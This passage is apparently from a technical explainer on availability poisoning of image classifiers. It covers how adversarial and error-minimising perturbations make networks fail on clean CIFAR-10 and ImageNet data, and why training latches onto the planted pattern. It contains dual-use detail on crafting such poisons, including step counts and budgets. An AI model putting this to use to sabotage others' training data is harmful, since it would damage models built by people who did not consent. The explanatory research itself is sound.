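On CIFAR-10, the rule moved each class three places along the list, so the perturbations made the crafting model classify cats as frogs and frogs as trucks.

Because the crafting model is fixed, the attacker can perturb each image separately. Fowl and colleagues note that this suits a social media company, which receives its users' photographs over time, whereas error-minimising noise requires the whole dataset at once. But the attacker first needs clean data to train a good crafting model. The perturbations are also slow to compute. Liu and colleagues found that the class-targeted version took about 11 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with less than half an hour for error-minimising noise.

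Huang and colleagues had already tried sample-wise adversarial perturbations and concluded that these perturbations could not stop a network from learning. They used 20 gradient steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. The number of steps makes a large difference. A ResNet-18 reached 16.53% clean accuracy when the perturbations were made with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. In separate experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that class-targeted perturbations made with ten steps left clean accuracy at 61.84%.

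An attack that fools a trained model more often is not always a better poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built an attack that combined colour shifts, small distortions of shape and pixel noise. It fooled a ResNet-18 trained on clean data on every image, but another ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images still reached 80.00% accuracy on clean data. The victim is a new network, so fooling the crafting model can harm it only through what it learns from the perturbed images.

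With 250 steps, the accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 on clean data fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, and four other networks ended between 6.11% and 10.98%. In the same comparison, error-minimising noise left 19.85%. Both attacks still work in 2026 measurements. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.17% for error-minimising noise and 11.21% for adversarial perturbations. Which attack lowers accuracy more can depend on the set-up. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, Li and colleagues) reports 13.20% and 22.51% respectively.

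Both methods also work when the attacker controls only some classes, as long as the perturbations cover every image of those classes. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face recognition dataset of 10,575 people, using noise they had computed from photographs of other people. The trained network recognised 16% of clean photographs of those 50 people and 86% of photographs of everyone else. Fowl and colleagues repeated the experiment with class-targeted perturbations and reduced accuracy on clean photographs of the 50 people from 16% to 8%.

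### The same images without their perturbations

A new network could still fit the perturbed images, even though the perturbations raised the loss on the crafting model. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images, and it classified 99.99% of them correctly. When tested on the unperturbed originals, it classified 6.16% correctly.

| Victim model | Poisoned training images | Their unperturbed originals |
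|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.95% | 10.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.99% | 6.16% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.99% | 6.80% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.99% | 7.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.94% | 6.15% |

A training image and its original show the same frog in the same pose, and no pixel value differs by more than eight brightness steps. Yet the ResNet-18 scores 6.16% on the originals, almost the same as its 6.25% on the test set. If it had learned to recognise these particular photographs, it should have done much better on the originals than on photographs it had never seen. Everything it gained from training on an image therefore depended on the perturbation.

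Error-minimising noise gives the same result. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 correctly classified 23.87% of the unperturbed originals, close to its 24.82% accuracy on test images.

According to Fowl and colleagues, poisoning reverses which images are adversarial. The poisoned images were adversarial examples for the crafting model, which had trained on clean images. The victim model trained on poisoned images, so clean images act as adversarial examples for it, and it misclassifies them even though they differ from the poisoned versions by a change too small to see.

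### Cat features labelled "dog"

An accuracy of 6% also needs explaining, because guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%. A network that had learned nothing about ordinary photographs should do no worse than guessing, so this one must be making systematic errors.

Fowl and colleagues' explanation draws on work by Ilyas and others, who found that networks rely partly on faint features that people don't notice but that help tell real cats from real dogs. To make the crafting model mistake a dog for a cat, the attacker adds a perturbation containing the faint features that the model has learned to associate with cats. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its label is still "dog".

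If every dog in the training set carries cat features, those features predict the label "dog" almost perfectly. Learning this association lowers the victim's training loss, and its training accuracy quickly rises to nearly 100%. The same features raised the crafting model's loss because that model had learned from real cats to associate them with the label "cat", which the victim has not.

A clean photograph of a cat contains cat features, which the victim model has learned to associate with the label "dog". Clean photographs of dogs cause a similar problem, because faint dog features appeared in training on images labelled as another class. Error-minimising noise adds a pattern that clean images lack, so the model has to classify them without it. Adversarial perturbations instead add features that clean images contain and pair them with the wrong label, which is how accuracy can fall below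 chance.

The victim's mistakes fit this explanation. Fowl and colleagues compared the wrong classes that the crafting model assigned to the perturbed images with the victim's predictions on clean test images, and found the same pairs of classes in both. If the attack had pushed images of dogs towards "cat", the victim classified clean images of cats as dogs.

Their results on ImageNet show the same pattern. With the usual budget, perturbations that only raised the loss cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while class-targeted ones cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without a target, the attack pushes images from many classes towards a small number of wrong ones. If dogs, buses and teapots all receive the same added features, those features are of little use for predicting the correct label, and the victim model is less likely to learn them. Giving each class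 a fixed target prevents this.

The attack's effectiveness also depends on the model used to craft the perturbations. Adversarial training teaches a network to disregard the faint features, and a ResNet-18 trained on data perturbed using such a network still reached 81.79% clean accuracy. The attacker has few faint features to exploit in an adversarially trained model, and altering the more visible ones takes larger changes than the budget allows.

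### The relabelling test

If the perturbed images contain useful features under the wrong labels, relabelling the images to match those features should make them useful again. Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label that the crafting model assigned to it. A picture of a dog with cat features was labelled "cat", which looks wrong to a person. They trained a new ResNet-18 on the relabelled images.

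A classifier trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels reached only 6.25% accuracy on clean data. Replacing those labels with the crafting model's full lists of probabilities raised clean accuracy to 75.69%, even though the new labels contradicted the visible pictures. Using only the model's most probable class as the label gave 78.98%.

The labels alone might have explained the improvement. They come from a network trained on clean CIFAR-10, so they could pass on some of what that network learned even if the images contained nothing useful. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the crafting model label images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained a new network on the result. It reached 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is well above chance, so the labels do carry some information, but most of the improvement has to come from the perturbed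 images.

The network trained on relabelled images is still more than 15 points less accurate than a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, which reaches 94.56%. This gap is unsurprising because the visible shapes in the relabelled images mostly didn't match their labels.

In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabelled class-targeted images to match their targets and removed every photograph of a cat from the training set. The only images labelled "cat" were then pictures of other things with cat features added, yet the trained network could recognise clean photographs of cats.

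The same network failed on frogs. Every image labelled "frog" had been a perturbed cat, so deleting the cats left no images with that label. The photographs of frogs were still in the training set, but they were labelled "truck", and the network tended to call clean frogs trucks. It had evidently learned from the frogs themselves as well as from the features added to them, so adversarial perturbations do not stop a network from learning from the original picture.

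Networks trained on relabelled data are an artificial case, since relabelling requires the attacker's crafting model or one like it. But *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* shows through reweighting experiments that networks trained on the poisoned images with their original labels also learn useful features. After adversarial poisoning, retraining only the last layer on 5,000 clean images brought clean accuracy back to 69.99%, and the features became more useful as the poisoned training went on. After sample-wise error-minimising noise, the same retraining brought clean accuracy to only 39.56%, barely above the 35.97% for a network whose other layers were random. Huang and colleagues were right to the extent that networks trained on their noise learn very little about the pictures, though they do learn something.

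## Why training relies on the planted feature

A network trained on poisoned photographs relies almost entirely on the noise, even though the frogs also predict the labels. This is partly because a pattern too faint to see can still be large in the one direction that affects the classifier's output. The other reason is how much the network learns from each of two features when both predict the same label.

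### The size of a faint pattern

Take a class-wise random pattern with the usual budget, so that each of the 3,072 values in an image goes up or down by 8/255. The length of the pattern, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. The photographs themselves differ by much more than this. A value in a CIFAR-10 image typically lies about 0.25 from its average, so a whole photograph lies about $\sqrt{3072}\times 0.25\approx 14$ from the average photograph, eight times the length of the pattern.

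The photograph's 14 units are spread over 3,072 directions, while the pattern's 1.74 units all lie in one. A linear classifier that uses the pattern as its weights measures only the image's component along that direction. Photographs vary along a typical random direction with a standard deviation of only about 0.25, the same as for a single pixel value.

Suppose an attacker adds a pattern to every image of one class and the same pattern with its signs reversed to every image of another. Each class moves 1.74 in opposite directions, so their centres lie about seven standard deviations from the midpoint between them and the classes hardly overlap. If each of ten classes gets its own independent random pattern instead, the centres of any two classes move about 2.46 apart, and each centre is almost five standard deviations from the midpoint.

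Larger images make it easier for the attacker to plant a pattern that stands out from the natural variation between photographs. If each value changes by a fixed amount, the pattern's length grows with the square root of the number of values, while the variation of photographs along a random direction stays about the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives the pattern a length of about 12, or nearly 50 standard deviations of that variation.

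Sample-wise noise can work in the same way if the perturbations within a class share a component. Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of error-minimising perturbations, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.12 within a class and 0.002 between classes. A similarity of 0.12 implies that the shared component has about $\sqrt{0.12}\approx 0.35$ of the perturbation's full length, which gives it a length of up to 0.61. That maximum is about 2.4 standard deviations of the variation between photographs along the shared component, if they vary as much in that direction as in a random one.

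### A theorem that does not reach CIFAR-10

A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier sorts every example into its correct class. Zhu and colleagues prove that class-wise random noise makes a dataset linearly separable when the images are large enough. For $N$ images with $d$ values each, $C$ classes, and patterns whose values are $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ by coin flip, the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

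$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof uses the classifier described earlier, whose weights are the patterns, so an image's own pattern adds $d\epsilon^2$ to the score for the correct class. Two conditions are then sufficient. The photograph must change any score by less than a third of that amount, and the product of any two different patterns must be less than a quarter of it. If both hold, the correct class scores at least 2/3 of $d\epsilon^2$ and every other class at most 7/12, so the classifier gets the image right. The exponentials limit the chance that one of these conditions fails, and the factor $NC$ comes from adding up that chance over every pairing of an image with a pattern.

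For CIFAR-10, $d\epsilon^2$ is about 3.02, so the first exponential is $e^{-0.168}\approx 0.85$. The second is negligible. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the formula gives

$$1 - 500{,}000 \times 1.69 \approx -845{,}000$$

Every probability is at least zero, so the theorem gives no information at this size. With the same number of images and classes, the bound becomes positive only at about 253,000 values per image, or a colour photograph of roughly 290 by 290 pixels. At CIFAR-10's resolution, the attacker would need a budget of about 73 brightness steps instead of eight for the bound to be positive.

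The bound is loose because it adds up half a million small risks and because the proof's conditions are stricter than necessary. The first condition limits a photograph's effect on a score to a third of 3.02, or about 1.0. A CIFAR-10 photograph typically changes a score by about 0.9, so roughly one pairing in four would break this condition. The classifier can still be right then, because only the differences between scores matter. Much of the photograph's effect also comes from the average image, which shifts the scores of all photographs alike, and a constant term could remove that shift.

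The evidence for CIFAR-10 is therefore experimental. The classifier built from the patterns labeled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The theorem still supports the geometric argument about size, since $\epsilon$ can shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as images get larger.

### A model with two weights

Separability means a classifier could use the planted feature alone, but it does not explain why training would neglect the photograph, which also helps predict the label. We can work out the reason by hand using a logistic regression with two features.

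Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The natural feature stands for everything useful in the photograph. It equals $y$ in 90% of examples and $-y$ in the other 10%. The planted feature is $1.74y$ in every poisoned training example, and in clean data it is just noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. (The same noise is present in the poisoned images, but it is small beside 1.74 and the example ignores it.) The model computes a score

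$$s = a \times \text{natural} + w \times \text{planted}$$

and predicts the sign of $s$. Training lowers the average of $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The quantity $ys$ is called the margin: it is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident.

On clean training data, the planted feature doesn't help predict the label, so its weight $w$ settles at zero. The natural weight settles at $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, where the model's confidence matches the natural feature's 90% reliability. Accuracy is 90% on both the training data and new clean data.

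Training on the poisoned data starts with both weights at zero, and the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1.74 for the planted feature and $0.9-0.1=0.8$ for the natural feature. With a learning rate of 1, the planted feature's weight $w$ becomes 0.87 and the natural feature's weight $a$ becomes 0.40. The planted feature now adds $0.87\times 1.74\approx 1.5$ to the margin of every training example, and the natural feature subtracts at most 0.4, so training accuracy is 100% after one step.

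*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes a similar comparison for natural shortcuts. In its linear model, the real feature has size $\beta_c$ and always agrees with the label, while the shortcut has size $\beta_s$ and agrees in a fraction $\alpha$ of examples. The shortcut dominates when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$, which is when its weight gets the larger first step. An attacker who perturbs every image sets $\alpha$ to 1, the value most favourable to the attack.

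### The natural weight levels off

After the first step, the two weights behave very differently. Once the margins are large, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$ is close to $e^{-ys}$, and the average loss is approximately

$$e^{-1.74w}\left(0.9\,e^{-a} + 0.1\,e^{a}\right)$$

Raising $w$ always lowers this, so $w$ keeps growing. The natural weight appears only in the brackets, which are smallest when $0.9e^{-a}=0.1e^{a}$. This gives $e^{2a}=9$ and

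$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$$

which is half its value after clean training.

An example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model still gives the wrong label. At $w=4$ and $a=1.1$, the 90% of examples whose natural feature agrees with their label each have a margin of about 8.1 and a pull of 0.0003. The 10% whose natural feature disagrees each have a margin of about 5.9 and a pull of 0.003. The second group is one-ninth the size of the first, but each of its examples pulls about nine times as hard, so the two groups balance and the natural weight stays where it is.

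Both pulls are tiny compared with the 0.5 that every example started with. The model has fitted all its training data, including the 10% that the natural feature misclassifies, so the data now produce almost no gradient. Clean training never reaches this state. The misclassified 10% keep pulling at 0.9 each, the correctly classified examples pull the other way, and the two balance when the natural weight is 2.2.

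On clean data, the planted feature is noise, and the model multiplies that noise by $w$. The prediction follows the natural feature unless the noise is large enough to outvote it. The chance that it follows is $\Phi(a/0.25w)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Following the natural feature is right 90% of the time and going against it is right 10% of the time, so

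$$\text{clean accuracy} = 0.1 + 0.8\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.1}{0.25\,w}\right)$$

| Stage of poisoned training | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Steps at learning rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 100% | 87% | 1 |
| $w=4$ | 100% | 79% | about 600 |
| $w=14$ | 100% | 60% | about 20 billion |
| Limit of endless training | 100% | 50% | never reached |

(The first row uses the actual weight of 0.40. In a real run, the natural weight would still be a little short of 1.1 at $w=4$, and clean accuracy would be about 77%.)

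The model keeps its weight on the natural feature throughout training. Clean accuracy falls because the weight on the planted feature also keeps growing, so harmless variation in clean photographs causes large, random changes in the score. This decline doesn't show up in training accuracy, which has been at 100% since the first step.

As the last column shows, each additional unit of planted weight takes almost six times as many steps as the one before. In practice, the linear model would therefore never get near 50%, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the example.

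### The link to maximum margins

The drift towards the planted feature is a case of a general theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with logistic loss on linearly separable data. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, because scaling up any classifier that gets everything right lowers it further. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

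$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the result, the length of the weight vector grows without limit while its direction converges.

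The proof uses the same fading of the gradient. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so they alone determine the final direction. In the worked example, increasing the natural weight raises the margins of the 90% and lowers those of the 10% by the same amount. The shortest vector that gives both groups a margin of 1 therefore has a natural weight of zero and a planted weight of $1/1.74\approx 0.57$. The natural weight's finite value of 1.1 is part of the remainder, which the $\ln t$ term slowly outgrows.

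$\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ does not depend on the proportions 90% and 10%, so a single contradicting example would give the same solution. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a version of this for models with several shortcuts. The paper is about repairing models with edited images, and its contradicting example is a faulty edit that changes what an image shows but keeps its old label. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one such example reduced accuracy to zero after 873 gradient steps on inputs whose shortcuts pointed to the wrong class.

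If the natural feature were right in every training example, the maximum-margin solution would use both features in proportion to their sizes, 1 to 1.74. Clean accuracy would then be $\Phi(2.3)$, or about 99%, and the attack would fail. The linear attack therefore depends on photographs that the natural feature misclassifies. Real datasets always have some, such as a photograph of a frog that looks like a leaf, and the planted pattern lets the model fit them without adding training error.

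The attack also depends on the planted feature never being wrong. Alavi shows that when both features are sometimes wrong, independently of each other, each weight settles at the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right, divided by the feature's size. If the attacker put the opposite pattern on 1% of the images by mistake, those few counterexamples would be enough to keep the gradient from vanishing in this model. The planted weight would stop at $\ln 99/1.74\approx 2.6$, the natural weight would recover to 2.2, and clean accuracy would return to almost exactly 90%.

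### When the natural feature is perfect

A model can rely on a large shortcut even when a natural feature is always right, if it has other ways to fit the examples where the shortcut is wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model one feature that always equalled the label and a shortcut that was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of training examples. The other 298 features were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model had 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

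This model used the shortcut to fit 90% of the examples and used the noise in each remaining example to fit the rest. That solution needs smaller weights than one based on the reliable feature, because a small weight on a large feature gives a large margin. Maximising the margin therefore favours features that are large as well as reliable, and a planted pattern can be both.

To counter this, Puli and colleagues designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which encourages equal margins on all examples. In their setting, only the reliable feature gives equal margins, and the new losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. Against an availability attack, these losses would probably increase reliance on the planted feature. In the two-weight example, only the planted feature gives every training example the same margin, so equal margins would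 require a natural weight of zero.

### Deep networks lose more accuracy

Real linear classifiers lose little accuracy to poisoning, as the worked example would suggest. In a 2026 study of why unlearnable examples work, Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 lowered a linear model's clean accuracy from 39.13% to 32.09%, but a ResNet-18's from 94.45% to 24.17%. They also tested networks of intermediate depth and found that the loss grew with depth.

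The main difference between the worked example and a deep network is that the example supplies the natural feature, so training only has to choose a weight for it. A deep network starts with random layers and has to learn to detect frogs and trucks from pixels. That takes many epochs of steady gradient, but on poisoned data the gradient fades as soon as the network can detect the planted pattern.

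LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this happens in a small network that does learn its features. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third value is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of examples.

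Their network has two layers and trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step. At first, the XOR feature and the shortcut both grow exponentially at a similar rate, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it soon determines the predictions. In the second phase, the growth of the XOR feature is multiplied by $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut has produced. The gradient fades as in the logistic example, but here this stops the network from building the XOR feature in the first place.

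A network trained on XOR with a shortcut, for enough steps that it would have learned XOR without one, is right on nearly every input where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on nearly every input where it disagrees. If the shortcut were random, as a planted feature is on clean data, accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

The proof requires the shortcut to be almost perfectly reliable. In simulations with 100 input values and a shortcut that failed more often, the counterexamples kept the loss from vanishing, the shortcut's weight shrank again, and several neurons learned XOR at around step 500. This fits the earlier finding that clean accuracy was 69.68% when an attack covered half of CIFAR-10, since the unaltered half kept supplying gradient that the noise could not remove. A fully poisoned dataset has no such examples. The proof supports the mechanism, but it doesn't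 predict how much clean accuracy a ResNet-18 will lose, because classifying photographs is very different from learning XOR, and a frog has many features that vary in difficulty.

Depth may also magnify the perturbation. Zhu, Miao and colleagues point out that a linear model works directly on the pixels, where the budget limits any change, whereas a deep network can amplify a small change from layer to layer. This could make a poisoned image's features very different from those of the original photograph. Both explanations could be true, and the group's comparison of depths does not distinguish between them.

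### Which feature wins in a conflict

Zhu and colleagues tested a poisoned ResNet-18 on images that combined a photograph from one class with noise from another. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, the model chose the noise's class 99.91% of the time and the photograph's class 0.00% of the time. When shown the noise alone, it chose the correct class 99.98% of the time.

The result alone can't show that the network has learned nothing about photographs. In the two-weight model at $w=4$, the planted feature contributes about 7 to the score and the natural feature 1.1, so the planted feature would determine the prediction whenever the two conflicted. Yet that model still classifies 79% of clean examples correctly, because they have no planted feature to override the natural one. The ResNet-18 did badly on both tests, and its 10.00% accuracy on clean images is the better evidence that it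 makes little use of the photographs.

Another measurement suggests that poisoned networks become more like linear models. Zhu and colleagues blended pairs of images and compared the network's output for each blend with the same blend of its outputs for the two original images. For a linear model, the two would be identical. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 for a network trained with class-wise error-minimising noise and 0.0189 for one trained on clean images. Some of this gap could come from a difference in the overall scale of the outputs, but it is consistent with research they cite by Kalimeris and others, which found that networks first learn a roughly linear function of their inputs and add complexity later. When a linear function can detect the planted pattern, little loss remains to drive the network to learn anything more complex.

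### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias usually helps, since simple rules tend to carry over to new data, but it becomes a weakness when the simplest rule that fits the training data is a shortcut.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between features as a problem of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images as briefly as possible. You first describe a model and then correct its mistakes, so the total cost is

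$$\text{cost of the model} + N \times \text{average cost of its errors per example}$$

A model has a short description if a network can learn it from few examples. With little data, the length of the description matters more than the model's errors, so a simple shortcut is the better choice. As the data grows, the errors add up until a more complex but more accurate feature becomes better.

One test of this used handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable shortcut. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit's shape. Across this and a second type of task, the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to the other correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976.

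A planted feature is easy to learn and makes no errors on the training set, so switching to the shape of a frog would require a longer description without reducing errors, however large $N$ becomes. If this account carries over to poisoning, which Marty and colleagues did not test, collecting more data from the same attacker would not help the victim. Adding unaltered images would help, because the planted feature makes errors on them.

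The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects how strongly simplicity bias favours the shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. The training images were handwritten digits with one pixel added as a shortcut. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but when the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and Muon did better.

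Most of the theory above concerns plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a solution other than the maximum-margin one. *Position* (2026) cites a proof by Lyu and Li that extends the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In Lyu and Li's experiments on digits and CIFAR images, margins kept growing after the networks had fitted every training example. A poisoned network fits every training example within a few epochs, so most of its training happens after that point.

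## Whether the poisoned model is overfitting

People use the word "overfitting" in at least three ways, and the poisoned model matches some of them much better than others. The model fits every training image but fails on ordinary photographs, which looks like textbook overfitting. Feng and colleagues called it overfitting in 2019, and *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* lists overfitting among the explanations that researchers have offered since.

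### Three meanings of overfitting

In its broadest sense, overfitting is a gap between a model's results on its training data and its results on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definition from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works. For a classifier $h$, let $L_S(h)$ be the share of the training sample $S$ that it gets wrong. Let $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ be the probability that it gets a new example wrong, where the example is a random draw from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The generalisation gap is

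$$\Delta = |L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)|$$

A model overfits if it fits its training data very well but is much less accurate on new examples. A perfect fit isn't enough, because deep networks often fit all their training data and still do well on new examples.

A narrower meaning of overfitting is memorisation. The model stores the answers to individual training examples instead of learning a rule that holds across them, so it has no rule to apply to new examples.

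Engineers also use "overfitting" more loosely, for a model that relies on a regularity found only in its training distribution. Such a model has learned a real rule that works on new data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) distinguishes memorisation from shortcut learning by which tests a model passes. A model that is right on the training images but wrong on new images from the same distribution uses what the paper calls overfitting features. A model that is right on both but wrong on images from a different distribution uses a shortcut.

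"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped positions. It had learned to classify by position, which worked for every training image. Classifying by shape would have worked too, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the same layout could not have shown which of the three rules the network was using.

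### The gap on two kinds of new image

The gap is defined over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which for a poisoned model could be either photographs with the attacker's perturbations or photographs without them. Zhu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on unseen images of both kinds, for five poisons on CIFAR-10. One of them, the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), computes its perturbations from a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train.

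| Poison | Poisoned validation accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random patterns | 100.0% | 10.46% |
| Class-wise patterns of sixteen blocks | 100.0% | 15.27% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 10.02% |
| NTGA | 99.98% | 10.10% |
| Autoregressive noise | 99.98% | 13.63% |

Training accuracy on such images is about 100%, so the gap is at most 0.02 points if new images carry the perturbations and 85 to 90 points if they don't. We can split the fall from training accuracy to clean accuracy into two parts:

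$$\underbrace{100 - 10.02}_{\text{training to clean}} = \underbrace{(100 - 99.99)}_{\text{training to poisoned validation}} + \underbrace{(99.99 - 10.02)}_{\text{poisoned validation to clean}}$$

With sample-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy falls by 0.01 points when the model moves to unseen images, and by another 89.97 when the perturbations are removed. Statistical learning theory deals with the first drop. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one distribution. If the class of possible models is simple enough and the sample large enough, training error is probably close to the error on new examples from that distribution.

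Poisoning doesn't contradict that result, because the theory doesn't apply to clean photographs. Zhu, Miao and colleagues point out that clean photographs come from a different distribution than poisoned ones.

A network trained on unpoisoned data can have a much larger gap between its accuracy on the training set and its accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on unaltered CIFAR-10, without random crops or a penalty on large weights. It got 100% of its training images and 85.75% of the test images right, a gap of more than 14 points. Their network with three hidden layers also reached 100% training accuracy but only 52.39% test accuracy, a gap of almost 48 points. If overfitting is measured by this gap, the poisoned ResNet-18 overfits less than either network.

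### Memorising random labels

Random labels show what memorisation looks like when a network can do nothing else. Training accuracy and clean accuracy are nearly the same as for a poisoned network, as noted earlier, but the two cases differ on held-out data from the same source as the training set:

| Training data | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy, same source | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
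| Unaltered images (Inception) | 100% | 85.75% | 85.75% |
| Random labels (Inception) | 100% | about 10% | 9.78% |
| Error-minimising noise (ResNet-18) | 100% | 99.99% | 10.02% |

The middle row shows 10% because the labels of held-out images were picked at random from ten classes, so no model can predict them more than about one time in ten. Nothing the network learned about the training labels helps it predict the label of a new image, whereas what the poisoned network learned works on almost every perturbed image.

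Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixel values, and their networks still reached zero training error. Networks can therefore memorize tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, but a poisoned network may not need to do this to fit its training data.

A network can both learn a rule and memorise the exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still learned from the correct ones and memorised the rest. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

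Held-out accuracy gives a rough idea of how many exceptions a network has to memorise. The Inception network trained on clean CIFAR-10 gets 14.25% of new images wrong, so its rule would presumably fail on a similar share of the training images if it hadn't trained on them. That is about 7,000 of the 50,000 images, and the network fitted all of them. The same estimate for the ResNet-18 with error-minimising noise is about five images. The estimate is crude, since training on an image can also improve the rule itself, but the difference is so large that the poisoned network almost certainly memorises far less than the clean one.

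### DeepConfuse and the noise-only test

Feng and colleagues based their claim about overfitting on an experiment with their own attack, DeepConfuse. It uses one network, the noise generator, to produce a perturbation for any image, and a second network as the victim. The generator is trained on the attacker's two-level objective described earlier, which is to maximize the victim's loss on clean images after it trains on the perturbed ones.

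Feng and colleagues first tried updating the two networks in turn, but neither settled down. Their solution was to separate the updates:

1. Start a new victim with random parameters and train it on perturbed images. Keep the generator fixed, and record the victim's parameters and the batch of images at every step.
2. Go back through the record. At each step, work out how one update on the perturbed batch would change the victim, and adjust the generator so that the changed victim has a higher loss on the clean batch.
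3. Repeat with another new victim, 500 times in all.

In symbols, with $g_\xi$ for the generator and $\theta_i$ for the victim's recorded parameters, the second stage is

$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi\,\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\,y\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. The clean image $x$ in the last term carries no noise, so the generator can raise that loss only by changing what the victim learns in the update to $\theta'$. This is a closer approximation to the attacker's real goal than error-minimising noise, whose formula has no term for clean data.

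Feng and colleagues trained new classifiers on the perturbed images and saw a clear gap between training and test accuracy. They conjectured that the model "over-fits" to the noise. To check, they gave the classifiers only the noise and counted how often the prediction matched the label of the image the noise came from. They did this on MNIST (handwritten digits), a two-class subset of ImageNet (photographs of jellyfish and bulbuls, a type of bird), and CIFAR-10.

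| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean training | Clean accuracy, poisoned training | Noise alone, training images | Noise alone, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32% | 0.25% | 95.62% | 95.15% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 88.5% | 54.2% | 88.87% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 78.57% | 72.98% |

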